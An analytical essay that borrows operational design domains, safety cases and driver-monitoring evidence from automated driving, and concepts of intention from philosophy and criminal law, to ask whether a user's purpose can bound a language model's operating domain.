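# User Intent as a Hidden Condition in the Operating Domains of Language Models

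## Operating domains for vehicles and for language models

An operating domain is the stated set of conditions that a system is designed for and that its makers argue it can handle safely. The idea is most developed in automated driving, where engineers call it the operational design domain, or ODD. Because no manufacturer can show that a car drives itself safely on every road and in all weather, each manufacturer specifies the roads and weather for which it can show this, and outside them the car hands back control or stops. Since 2023, several safety researchers have asked whether general-purpose AI systems, especially large language models, could have something similar. One difficulty is that the safety of a language model's answer often depends on what the user wants it for, which the model has no instrument to measure.

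The usual definition of an operating domain comes from J3016, a document in which the engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2020) reproduces the definition, in which the domain consists of the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system or feature thereof" is meant to function. These include, among others, restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. Each condition is called a domain attribute and has a permitted range of values. A "feature" is one function of the car, such as motorway driving, and a car may have several, each with its own domain. Only a Level 5 system has no such limits; *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, an ISO standard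 for writing domains down, describes its domain as unlimited. A chatbot that anyone may ask anything nominally has an unlimited domain too.

### One attribute, three uses

Take a motorway feature that may drive only on dry roads in daylight. ASAM, an association that writes standards for automotive testing, gives nearly this example in its OpenODD concept paper, and Mercedes-Benz has offered a close relative under the name DRIVE PILOT. The permit that the California DMV (2023) issued for DRIVE PILOT confined it to designated highways, in daylight, at no more than 40 miles per hour. The permit ruled out construction zones, flooded roads, heavy rain and heavy fog, along with any other weather found to impair the system. (Mercedes-Benz has since left the feature out of the facelifted 2026 S-Class in the United States, WardsAuto reported, while it works on a faster successor.)

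The attribute "dry" appears first in the specification. In *Defining the operating environment*, a guidance document for safety engineers, Hawkins explains that such limits come from what the sensors can detect and what the vehicle can physically do. The domain therefore includes lighting, because low sun can blind a camera, and road surface, because water and ice lengthen stopping distances. Once "dry" is in the specification, the engineers know which braking distances to design for. In California the specification also has legal force, because a manufacturer must identify the domain before the state will grant a deployment permit.

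Testers then use the same attribute to decide what to test. ASAM's paper lists who needs a domain in machine-readable form. A test engineer wants to know whether a given scenario falls inside the domain, and a data scientist wants to know which parts of it a library of scenarios leaves uncovered. Someone also has to write scenarios at the edge of the domain to find out whether the car copes with leaving it. For our feature, that means a great many runs on dry asphalt and some in which rain begins halfway. Hawkins warns that if the description omits a condition that affects safety, the engineers may never consider it, and the hazard will come as a surprise.

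The third use is on the road. Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023) describes a system with radar, lidar, cameras, microphones and a road moisture sensor, whose software also checks for signs that the weather is degrading the other sensors. If conditions are too poor, the driver cannot switch the feature on. If they become too poor during the drive, which is a domain exit, the car prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over, and if nobody responds, it brakes to a controlled stop with its hazard lamps on. A system's response to a domain exit is its fallback, and the stable state the fallback is meant to reach, usually a standstill, is a minimal risk condition.

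Some attributes need more than one instrument. DRIVE PILOT checks its location by satellite and independently by comparing signs, poles and guardrails with a detailed map. It tolerates a brief loss of lane markings because the map contains the lane's geometry, but a long loss triggers a request for the driver to take over. The specification, the tests and the sensors all refer to the same physical condition. For water on the road, the engineer sets a limit, the tester wets the track up to that limit, and the sensor measures the water. ASAM accordingly asks for attributes that are "measurable and verifiable", with a boundary that puts every value either inside or outside the domain.

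### What a safety case claims, and where

Manufacturers and operators of dangerous systems often have to write a safety case. UK Defence Standard 00-56, quoted in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), defines this as "a structured argument, supported by evidence", that the system is safe enough for one particular use in one particular environment. The British nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and the railways followed after accidents of their own. The regulator sets the goal, and the operator argues that it has met that goal. The method has critics, and Habli and colleagues, who favour it, acknowledge that robust evidence of its effectiveness is lacking and that it can degenerate into paperwork.

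The reference to a specific environment limits everything else in the definition. A braking test on dry asphalt is evidence only about dry asphalt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the choice of domain also largely determines which hazards a system must guard against. A car that never leaves the motorway needs no safety argument about children running out between parked cars. If the car is moved into a town, both the hazards and the evidence have to be worked out again.

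The manufacturer must still make an argument about the world outside the domain, but a much narrower one. In Hawkins's account, it must show that the car drives safely while the stated conditions hold, that the car detects when they cease to hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. If the car cannot detect that it has crossed one of the domain's limits, the second claim is unsupported.

Developers of the most capable AI models have also begun to write safety cases, though of a different kind. Habli and colleagues observe that these arguments mostly concern capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon and whether its controls hold, and don't refer to any particular place of deployment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on well-specified system boundaries,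 stable architectures and known failure modes, and that generative and agentic AI systems are "the opposite".

### Khlaaf's domain for general AI systems

One response is to give such systems a boundary, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed. Khlaaf wrote the paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, and it was posted to the preprint server arXiv only in June 2026.

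In safety engineering, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability. Both depend on where people use the system and for what job, but a general-purpose model comes with no statement of its intended use. An assessor would have to consider every application at once, and Khlaaf calls evaluating risk under those circumstances "intractable". Aviation authorities, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, rather than a generic vehicle for all domains. Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use, structured by an operating domain.

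Because the attributes in driving standards are things like road layout and weather, Khlaaf had to draw up new ones. There are five categories.

| Category | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use | Human health, law, finance, education |
| Users and agents | The roles people have around the system | End user, data subject, model owner, data labeller, human in the loop |
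| Vector | The part or interface through which a hazard arises | Training data, model parameters, source code, programming interface |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that may bear the harm | Age, disability, race, religion |
| Assets | What the organisation must protect | Data, computing resources, staff, money |

An assessor picks an application and works through the combinations, asking what could go wrong in each. One of Khlaaf's entries concerns a skin cancer classifier. The application is human health, the agent is the end user, the vector is training data and the protected characteristic is race. The hazard is that the training set under-represents some groups, so the system misses cancers on darker skin. The taxonomy is useful here because it makes an assessor examine a combination that a general accuracy audit could easily miss. It does not provide probabilities, which Khlaaf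 leaves to later research.

Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) doubt that the ODD can be transferred from cars to foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to many tasks. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, they call it "practically impossible" to construct an analogue. By an ODD they mean a systematic description of the possible inputs, and nobody can describe everything that a person might type. They disagree with Khlaaf less than this suggests, because they go on to assess the application built on the model, and Khlaaf also wants one assessment per application. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that the hazards of a system with a specific function can be foreseen, and that a narrow function removes some of them. For example, a system that gives medical advice has no need to ask its underlying model about chemical weapons, and they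 argue that its builders should make sure that it cannot.

Keeping a model within even a narrow function has proved hard. *OffTopicEval* (2025) measured whether models assigned a single job accept the questions that belong to it and refuse the rest. A Mistral model scored highest, at about 80 per cent, followed by a Qwen-3 model at about 78 per cent. GPT models scored between 62 and 73 per cent, and Llama-3 about 24 per cent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and *OffTopicEval* found that better prompting was a promising first remedy. The failure is also tractable because a reader can usually judge from the question alone whether it belongs, as when someone asks a pharmacy chatbot about tax law.

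Khlaaf's taxonomy has no category for an end user's purpose. Its second category lists roles and discusses purpose only for humans in the loop, where the word means the job a person does for the system, such as correcting its output or taking responsibility for a decision. Suppose two people ask a medical chatbot which common medicines are dangerous in combination, one to protect a patient and the other to poison a relative. The taxonomy would classify both the same way, as end users of the same interface in a human health application. This omission doesn't count against the scheme, because Khlaaf invites organisations to add their own categories. Adding a category for purpose is easy, but it would also have to work as "dry" does for the car, in the specification, in testing and while the system runs.

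### How well a described domain fits the real one

Even for cars, the written domain is an approximation. ASAM concedes that no list of attributes can be exhaustive, because open roads will always have conditions that the list omits.

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper from the University of York, Ryan and McDermid argue that people write an operational design domain (ODD) in human terms, such as rain, fog and road markings, while a machine-learning component receives arrays of numbers. The conditions in which the component performs well may therefore differ from those the ODD describes. It may work well in fog that makes driving hard for a person, yet fail because of something no driver would notice. They show an example in which an image-recognition system labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona,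 in which a test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The automated system had kept changing its classification of her and lost track of where she was heading.

They think that adding detail to the human description will not close this gap and may create false confidence. They would rather examine the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works, then build monitors and safeguards around the gaps. They do not know how feasible this is, and they report no experiments. The warning applies to language models with little change. A developer may write "medical questions from the general public" into a specification, but that does not guarantee that the model behaves uniformly across all such questions.

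Bloomfield and Rushby would divide the domain into smaller pieces. They consider a car whose main driving system relies on machine learning, with a simpler, conventionally engineered guard that can intervene. A single guard for all circumstances tends to brake too often and too hard, so they suggest several, each for its own "micro-ODD", a term they take from earlier work. In traffic, forward-looking radar with emergency braking may be enough. On the open highway, a guard should use cameras to see further ahead and adjust the speed. A detector recognises which micro-ODD the car is in and selects the matching guard. This reduces false alarms and makes interventions gentler, but safety now depends on the detector, which must itself be assured. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is realistic for driving because telling dense traffic from an open highway seems fairly simple.

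### The same words for opposite reasons

For a language model, the corresponding detector would have to sort requests, and some requests are hard to sort. A dual-use request is one whose answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. The question about medicines is one example. Another is a request to explain how a flaw in some server software lets an outsider take control, since the explanation would help an administrator fix the flaw and an intruder exploit it. The text of such a request shows the requested task, which is what the user asks the model to produce, but does not necessarily show the user's purpose.

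Developers most often use a safeguard classifier as the detector. This is a model that labels prompts or responses as allowed or disallowed under a written policy. It may check the prompt before the main model answers, or check the answer before the user receives it. When it flags a legitimate request as harmful (a false positive), the administrator with the unpatched server gets no help.

A road-moisture sensor gives the same reading on two equally wet roads because the roads are in the same condition. A classifier also gives the same output for two identical prompts, but the people who sent them may want opposite things. Can a user's purpose be one of the conditions that bound a language model's operating domain?

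## Whether a hidden condition can be a domain attribute

A sceptic would answer that purpose cannot bound a language model's domain, and might argue as follows.

1. A condition can be a domain attribute only if the system, or someone responsible for it, can tell when its value leaves the permitted range.
2. Nothing that the system observes reveals a requester's purpose.
3. No proxy for purpose, meaning something observable that stands in for it, stays reliable once users know that the system relies on it.

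Therefore purpose cannot be a domain attribute.

The argument has a gap even if all three premises are true, because the first allows someone other than the system to do the monitoring, while the second concerns only what the system observes. For example, a hospital that gives its own pharmacists access to a model has information about their reasons for using it that the model lacks. The second and third premises need evidence about language models and their users. This section tests only the first, a general claim about operating domains that engineers working on automated driving have had to deal with in practice.

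Much depends on whether "can tell" requires an instrument that measures the condition itself or only a good enough estimate of it.

### What the standards ask of an attribute

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) requires some form of the premise. Manufacturers must define attributes in a way "to allow the ADS [automated driving system] to be aware if it remains within" their limits. The specification's writer "shall provide the objective measurement for the attribute", which for rain might be millimetres per hour. ASAM's intended users likewise include a development engineer who needs "clear criteria how to detect at runtime" that the car is leaving its domain.

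These requirements exist because the car has to check its domain as it drives. In one of ISO's examples, a car may drive at 70 km/h when it is dry and 40 km/h when it rains. The car can follow that rule only if it or a dispatcher can detect rain. They also have to detect it early, because monitoring is meant to forecast a boundary while there is still time to respond.

None of this requires a sensor to register the condition directly. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) comes closest, because in its formal model the vehicle's sensors measure a value for each attribute at successive times and places. ISO leaves monitoring requirements, including accuracy, outside its scope, and it lets a safety operator or dispatcher do the monitoring during trials. French traffic law more explicitly allows a system to act on an estimate. A provision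 quoted by DGITM (2022), the French government's transport directorate, requires an automated system to request a takeover when it anticipates that its conditions of use "will probably no longer be met". The monitor in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* also relies on estimation, predicting a coming domain exit from a sequence of observations.

### Road friction

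For conventional physical components, such as one built for a certain temperature range, Ryan and McDermid write that "simple sensor checks" can show when conditions leave the safe range. Tyre grip on the road is also physical, but no simple check exists for it. The attribute "dry" in a motorway feature's specification is partly a proxy for grip, but an imperfect one, because a road without standing water can still have black ice, and tyres differ in grip. Langstrand and Rabi (2023), in *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction*, put the friction of a badly worn tyre at about 80 per cent of a new one's on the same surface.

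Engineers express grip as the coefficient of friction, the largest horizontal force the tyre can transmit divided by the load pressing on it. The coefficient runs from about 0.1 on ice to about 1 on dry asphalt. It is hard to observe because a tyre transmits only as much force as the driver or the control software demands. Gentle braking that uses a force of 0.2 times the load shows only that the coefficient is at least 0.2, so the road could be packed snow or dry asphalt. Ojala (2026) states in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that friction is generally observable only at the limit of the tyre's grip, which a carefully driven car seldom reaches. Langstrand and Rabi know of no cheap sensor that measures the coefficient directly.

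So cars estimate it. Temperature is the crudest clue, because a thermometer near freezing shows that ice is possible but not whether any has formed. Wheel slip is more informative. It compares the speed of the tyre's surface with the speed of the wheel over the road:

slip = (Rω − v) / |v|

Here R is the tyre's radius, ω its speed of rotation and v the speed over the road. A braking car that travels at 20 metres per second while its tyre surfaces turn at 19 has a slip of −0.05. The same braking force tends to produce more slip on some surfaces than on others, and some estimators use this in ordinary driving. Ojala cautions that the signal is noisy and does not always track friction from one surface to another. At high slip the picture is clearer, because the tyre is already giving all the force it can. The coefficient μ is then the combined horizontal force divided by the load:

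μ = √(Fx² + Fy²) / Fz

An ordinary car has no instrument to measure these forces either, so software works them out from the car's acceleration, wheel speeds, steering angle and engine torque.

Ojala tested eight versions of such software on a simulated drive over patches of differing grip. Their mean errors ranged from 0.10 to 0.29 on a scale from 0.1 to 1. The four versions that ignored a tyre whenever its slip was too small to be informative had mean errors of 0.14 or less. The other four kept updating regardless, and their mean errors were at least 0.26. These four were also badly overconfident, since the ranges they reported should have contained the true value about 68 per cent of the time but did so only 8 to 38 per cent of the time. Ojala's own method reduced the error to 0.05, though it works on a recording after the drive is over. Ojala expects worse performance in natural driving,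 because the simulated car accelerated, braked and steered sharply to make friction observable.

A car can also get a friction estimate from the cars ahead of it. Langstrand and Rabi propose that each vehicle passing through a bend send a short summary of its motion to a roadside unit, which estimates the friction each vehicle experienced and takes the median. In simulation, the worst error was about 10 per cent once 50 vehicles had passed. Estimates for single vehicles were about ten times worse than usual on violent manoeuvres absent from the training data. There are fewer figures from real roads. Using 21 test runs on snow and ice reported in a 2017 thesis, Langstrand and Rabi calculate that a commercial service from the Swedish company NIRA Dynamics had an average error of about 15 per cent.

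Sweden now collects such data nationally. According to ETSC's *Sweden uses real-time car data to detect slippy roads* (2025), its transport administration buys friction values that cars generate when a tyre reaches its limit and the anti-lock brakes or traction control activate. A researcher quoted in Luleå University of Technology's *New research enables private cars to inform the Swedish Transport Administration* (2026) calls the anti-lock reports highly reliable, whereas other systems in the car cover more road sooner but with greater uncertainty. The administration planned to use the data mainly to check its anti-icing work, a less demanding task than deciding whether an automated car may drive.

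An engineer can allow for an error of known size by assuming less grip than estimated. Once the brakes are on, a car needs v²/(2μg) metres to stop, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 60 km/h and an estimated coefficient of 0.4, that is about 35 metres. If the estimate may be 0.1 too high, the engineer plans for 0.3 and 47 metres, and the car slows down or leaves a longer gap. If it may be 0.29 too high, the planned distance rises to almost 130 metres, and driving at that speed makes little sense. Both error figures are averages from Ojala, so a real margin would have to be wider. Friction can therefore bound a domain without direct measurement if the error is known and modest. The overconfident estimators would fail that condition even when their estimates happened to be accurate, because they understate their error.

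### Driver attention

Road friction stays the same whether or not a car is estimating it, but a hidden condition such as driver attention can change because the driver knows that the car is checking.

Driver-assistance systems at SAE Level 2 steer, brake and accelerate but depend on the driver to watch the road throughout. ISO keeps the driver's role out of the operational design domain and covers conditions inside the vehicle in an annex, under the broader heading of "operational design conditions". The driver's attention is therefore not formally a domain attribute, but a Level 2 system is unsafe without it. The car infers attention from proxies, such as the torque of the driver's hands on the steering wheel or the direction of the driver's gaze.

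The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined how well this worked in Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. Investigators had enough data on 109 of these to calculate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver, and in 59 cases it was five seconds or more. The drivers had crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria", so the proxy was within its permitted range even though they weren't paying attention. Another 145 crashes involved a loss of control where grip was low, for instance on wet roads.

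Crash files cannot show how often the monitor kept a driver attentive, and NHTSA acknowledges that gaps in Tesla's data leave the true crash rate uncertain. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier among manufacturers for combining a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with loose limits on where and how Autopilot would operate. That criticism applies to Tesla's combination of the two rather than to driver monitoring in general.

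Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), headed "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse", counts 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all of them updated by January 2026. The update made warnings more prominent and checks stricter in some situations. It also suspended drivers from Autopilot for one week if the system had repeatedly had to cut them off. In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this was enough, after a preliminary analysis found 20 crashes in updated cars. The crash count alone does not show that the remedy failed, because that depends on how far the cars had driven, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage.

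The problem persists. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a member of Congress urged the government to act, citing an NBC News count of 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. The count doesn't measure how common this is, because it includes only videos that people chose to post, but the videos suggest that the monitor does not reliably detect inattention.

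Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, tracks the driver's eyes and head with a camera, which is a closer proxy for attention than hands on a wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two fatal crashes in which a Ford using the system hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed. NTSB (2026) listed the limitations of driver monitoring among the safety issues. It found that Ford's monitor "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement" (quoted in Collision Repair Mag). One of the two drivers was also impaired by alcohol. Ford responded that investigators had found no equipment failure or quality defect in BlueCruise.

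The investigators did not conclude that a driver's hidden state cannot be monitored. NTSB's recommendations included systems that detect distraction better and changes to BlueCruise that would reduce excessive speeding. Reducing speed addresses inattention indirectly, because a slower car gives an inattentive driver more time to recover.

### Sensing, estimating and restricting

Engineers have used three methods to keep a condition in range, and they make different demands on what anyone knows.

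Sensing is the simplest to argue for, and the one the strict premise assumes. A car can detect rain or darkness while it drives and respond at once, but sensors still miss things. Claims Journal reports that in March 2026 NHTSA stepped up an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas over concern that their Full Self-Driving system may fail to detect problems, or to warn the driver, when visibility is poor.

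Estimation needs a margin, and somebody has to choose its size. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to make that choice explicit. Its method gives each set of operating conditions a score between 0 and 1, according to how closely it resembles recorded conditions known to belong to the domain. Conditions count as inside if the score reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using held-back recorded data and a "false-exclusion budget", the share of suitable conditions they are prepared to exclude by mistake. The boundary is as sharp as ASAM wants, even though the evidence behind it is a matter of degree. The method protects less well against including unsuitable conditions by mistake. It guarantees that every unsuitable condition in the recorded data falls outside the domain, but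 an unrecorded one may still score above the threshold.

Any such calibration requires cases in which the truth is known. For friction, researchers can measure it by towing a wheel over the road, and each activation of a car's anti-lock brakes also shows the limit of the available grip. Whether a driver was paying attention is harder to verify, although video and vehicle logs often show this after a crash.

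Restricting a system's use means that conditions are checked earlier, often by another party. ISO allows a manufacturer to define a domain as a geofenced zone, and everything inside the zone then belongs to the domain unless the manufacturer excludes it. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues write in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) that a system's network should leave out roads whose conditions exceed the system's abilities. Someone surveys the road in advance, and the car then only has to determine its location. Tesla's one-week suspension applies the same method to people by withholding access based on a driver's record.

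A restriction is less reliable when the condition it depends on can change after being checked. The layout of a surveyed junction will probably be the same next month, but its surface may freeze overnight. A driver can pass every check and become inattentive seconds later, so suspending drivers who have been inattentive before does not ensure that the rest are attentive now. Similarly, language-model developers who verify a user's profession before granting wider access have to judge how much they can infer from that check about a later request.

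### The form of the premise that survives

The strict reading of the first premise is too strong. It would rule out friction, which engineers can estimate and allow for, and conditions that a manufacturer secures by choosing the road. The standards don't require this reading either. On a weaker reading, which fits both cases better, a condition can bound an operating domain only if someone can keep it within its permitted range by sensing, estimating or restricting access. The error in doing so must be known under the actual conditions of use and small enough for the harm at stake.

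Under this version, Autopilot's original monitor would still not count as assurance of attention, because drivers could meet its criteria while ignoring a hazard that had been visible for several seconds. The sceptic also still has a good argument about purpose, but it now depends on measurement. Being hidden does not disqualify purpose, but a developer would have to show how often a proxy for it is wrong among real users making the kind of request in question.

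That will often be harder than for friction, because the developer may never find out what the user intended. A sliding tyre shows how slippery the road is. But when someone asks how a flaw in server software works, reads the answer and closes the window, the developer usually learns nothing more about why they asked.

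## The three meanings of user intent

Before a developer can measure how often a proxy for purpose is wrong, someone has to define what the proxy stands for. The usual phrase, "user intent", has at least three meanings: the requested task, the user's purpose, and the later use. Suppose a locksmith's apprentice and a burglar each ask a chatbot how to open a common type of door lock without the key. Both request the same task, an explanation of how to open the lock. Their purposes differ, because the apprentice wants to let locked-out customers into their homes and the burglar wants to get into somebody else's. The later use is what each of them does with the explanation, which may not match their purpose. The burglar may never try it, and the apprentice may quarrel with a neighbour next year and try it on the neighbour's door.

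The text of a request shows the task, at least roughly. The purpose is in the user's mind at the time of asking, and the later use has not happened yet. With a request like this one, any harm comes from the later use. Purpose matters for safety because it helps predict that use. A developer who knew every user's purpose would still have to predict the use, but could do so much more accurately than from the wording alone.

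### Intent as the requested task

Research on language technology has mostly dealt with the requested task, even where papers use the word "purpose". Web-search researchers have long sorted queries into navigational, informational and transactional ones. In *Understanding User Experience in Large Language Model Interactions*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) similarly sorted chatbot use into seven "user intents", including text assistance, information retrieval, advice and leisure. They started from categories developed for Bing Chat and had three annotators check them against 50 ChatGPT conversations. Leisure is close to a purpose, but most of the others are kinds of work, and "Use through API" is a way of connecting to the model. The apprentice and the burglar would fall in the same category, probably solving problems in specialised areas. This does no harm in their study, which was about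 user satisfaction.

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, offer a formal definition. Let τ(p) be the intent that a prompt p expresses, and let π(·|p) be the model's response distribution, meaning how probable each possible answer to p is. A model understands intent if two conditions hold for every pair of prompts p and q:

consistency: if τ(p) = τ(q), then π(·|p) = π(·|q)

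sensitivity: if τ(p) ≠ τ(q), then π(·|p) ≠ π(·|q)

Rewording a question should leave the answers unchanged, and asking for something else should change them. Because exact equality is too much to expect, Kunievsky and Evans add looser versions, in which an evaluator judges which prompts share an intent and the responses need only be similar. To test models, they translated prompts through a series of languages and back into English, which changed the wording but kept the meaning. They then calculated how much of the variation in responses came from intent, how much came from wording, and how much neither explained. Among five LLaMA and Gemma models, intent typically accounted for a larger share of the variation in the larger models, although the gains were uneven and often modest.

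This definition cannot separate the apprentice from the burglar when both type the same sentence, because τ depends only on the prompt and they therefore have the same intent by definition. Letting intent depend on the user as well would separate them, but sensitivity would then require the model to have two different response distributions for the same sentence. That is impossible unless the model receives another input that differs between the two people.

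Two users can share an intent even if they word their prompts differently. Kunievsky and Evans take intent to be what the user wants the model to say, so a question about a coin toss and a question about the sign of a random number share an intent if both call for a 1 or a 0 with equal probability. Similarly, if the apprentice mentions a locked-out customer and the burglar mentions that the owners are away until Sunday, they still want the same instructions. A model that helped the apprentice and refused the burglar would violate consistency, though most people would say that it had understood both. In the looser versions, an evaluator could instead label these two prompts by purpose, but could not do so if the wording were identical.

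This limits what the definition is useful for, but it is hardly a mistake, since the paper is about whether models respond to meaning or to phrasing. Earlier work by Giulianelli treated a communicative goal as a change from the present state of the world to an intended one. Kunievsky and Evans explicitly restrict the "world" to the exchange between user and model. The apprentice and the burglar want the same change in that exchange and differ only in what they want to happen at the house.

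### Asking "Why?"

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Its central example is a man who moves his arm to pump water, pumps water to refill a house's supply, and refills the supply to poison the people who live there. These are all descriptions of one action. Each answers "Why?" when asked about the one before it, and the last gives an intention behind all the others.

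Requests to a chatbot have the same structure. The burglar types a sentence to find out how a lock opens, wants to know that in order to enter a house, and wants to enter the house to steal jewellery. The apprentice's answers begin the same way and differ only when they reach the reason for opening the door. The requested task is an early answer to "Why?" and the purpose is a later one, so there is no obvious point at which to stop asking. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, wants to know about a software flaw to get into a server, wants to get in to write a report, and wants to write the report to pay the rent. A developer who makes purpose a domain attribute has to decide how far along such a series to look. The most important step for safety is probably the first one that affects other people, because that is where it matters who owns the server and whether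 the owner has agreed.

Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, adds that people reason in the opposite direction, from end to means. The burglar starts by wanting the jewellery and works back to a question about locks. The model receives only that question.

J. L. Austin's account of speech is useful for an earlier stage of interpretation. Austin distinguished uttering a meaningful sentence, what the speaker does in uttering it (asking, ordering, warning), and what the speaker brings about by uttering it, such as persuading someone. The words do not always settle which act a speaker performs. The encyclopedia entry *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. Likewise, "I'm locked out" could be a request for instructions or for a locksmith's phone number, so even identifying the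 requested task takes some inference. But the apprentice and the burglar match at all three of Austin's levels, since they utter the same sentence, make the same request with it and obtain the same explanation by it. A model could therefore identify every request correctly without identifying the reason for it.

### Four grades of culpability

Criminal lawyers have had to decide which states of mind count and how much. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962, recognises four grades, from purpose down to negligence. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that they were meant to replace words with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously" and "wickedly". According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), these provisions are the Code's most significant influence on American criminal law. The table applies the four grades to people who ask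 a chatbot how a flaw in server software works, where the harm is a server failure.

| Grade | Definition, shortened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Wants to bring down a company's server |
| Knowingly | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Sells the explanation to someone sure to carry out such an attack, and cares only about the fee |
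| Recklessly | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Tries the attack on a hospital's server out of curiosity, aware that it may crash |
| Negligently | The person should be aware of such a risk | Puts working attack code in a tutorial without considering who will read it |

In the Code, "with intent" means purposely. If a developer's safety policy forbids help for users "with malicious intent" in that sense, it covers only the first row. This seems too narrow, because the seller in the second row is as dangerous as the attacker.

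In a variant of Anscombe's pump example that resembles the seller's case, the man knows the water is poisoned but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. By Anscombe's test, this answer does not make the poisoning intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) holds that he does poison the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm. Under the Code, he would be acting knowingly, provided he was practically certain of the result.

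A court needs these fine distinctions to decide how much to blame someone. An operating domain is meant to mark where a system is safe, so the lower two grades matter there as well. A user in either grade can have a respectable purpose, like the writer of the tutorial, who wants to teach. A developer who could identify purposes without error would therefore still place that writer inside the domain. To guard against careless users, the developer would have to add other attributes, such as competence, or limit the answer for everyone.

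Legal liability aside, recklessness is also the closest analogy for the developer's own position. A developer whose model answers dual-use requests knowingly runs a risk, without aiming to cause harm and usually without being certain about any particular user. Deciding whether that risk is substantial and unjustifiable requires facts about everyone who sends such requests and about the good the answers do, more than facts about one person's state of mind.

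### Hidden purposes and unformed ones

So far each user has had one purpose, held at the time of asking. Real users are less tidy.

Some users have two purposes. A penetration tester may want an attack for a client's report and also plan to sell a copy. A cautious developer would treat the request as outside the model's operating domain if either purpose is harmful. The Model Penal Code has a similar rule for conditional purposes, which count unless the condition removes the harm that the law seeks to prevent. A burglar who will enter a house only if it is empty still has a burglar's purpose, but a neighbour who will open the door only if the owner asks does not. Mixed and conditional purposes are awkward to label, but in each case there is a fact about what the person intends.

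Other users have no purpose beyond the question. For example, someone watches a video about lock-picking and asks the chatbot how it works. Anscombe allows "for no particular reason" as a proper answer to "Why?", so the asking is intentional even without a further purpose. This user differs from a burglar who has decided to break in but has not yet acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the burglar's state "pure intending" and gives the example of someone who intends to review a book they have not opened. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a distinct mental state. Either way, the burglar already has an intention that the curious viewer lacks, even if both behave identically for now.

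Suppose the viewer runs short of money six months later, remembers the explanation and breaks into a flat. A classifier that had labelled the request harmless would have been right about the purpose but wrong about the later use. This resembles the surveyed junction that freezes overnight, except that the car can check the surface again when it arrives, while the developer cannot recheck or take back an answer the user has already read.

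An answer can also reach someone who never sent a request. If the apprentice posts the explanation on a forum and a burglar reads it there, the apprentice's purpose was legitimate throughout, but the apprentice may still be at fault. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe otherwise. Someone who strongly suspects what a particular reader is planning therefore cannot plead ignorance by choosing not to ask. Still, examining the apprentice's mind at the time of the request would not have revealed the reader's plans.

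Software agents separate the request from the person in another way. A shop owner tells an agent to find out whether the shop's website is secure, and the agent asks a second model how a certain server flaw lets outsiders in. *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes agents as running in a loop that generates new, unprogrammed paths to an objective. The owner may not know that the agent sent this question, and for Anscombe, the reply "I did not know I was doing that" makes "Why?" inapplicable. The agent's instructions do contain a partial answer, in text that a developer may be able to inspect, which is more than most human users supply. However, the instructions record only the task that the owner gave the agent. An intruder could give the same instructions about someone else's website, so the purpose of the person who gave them is still hidden.

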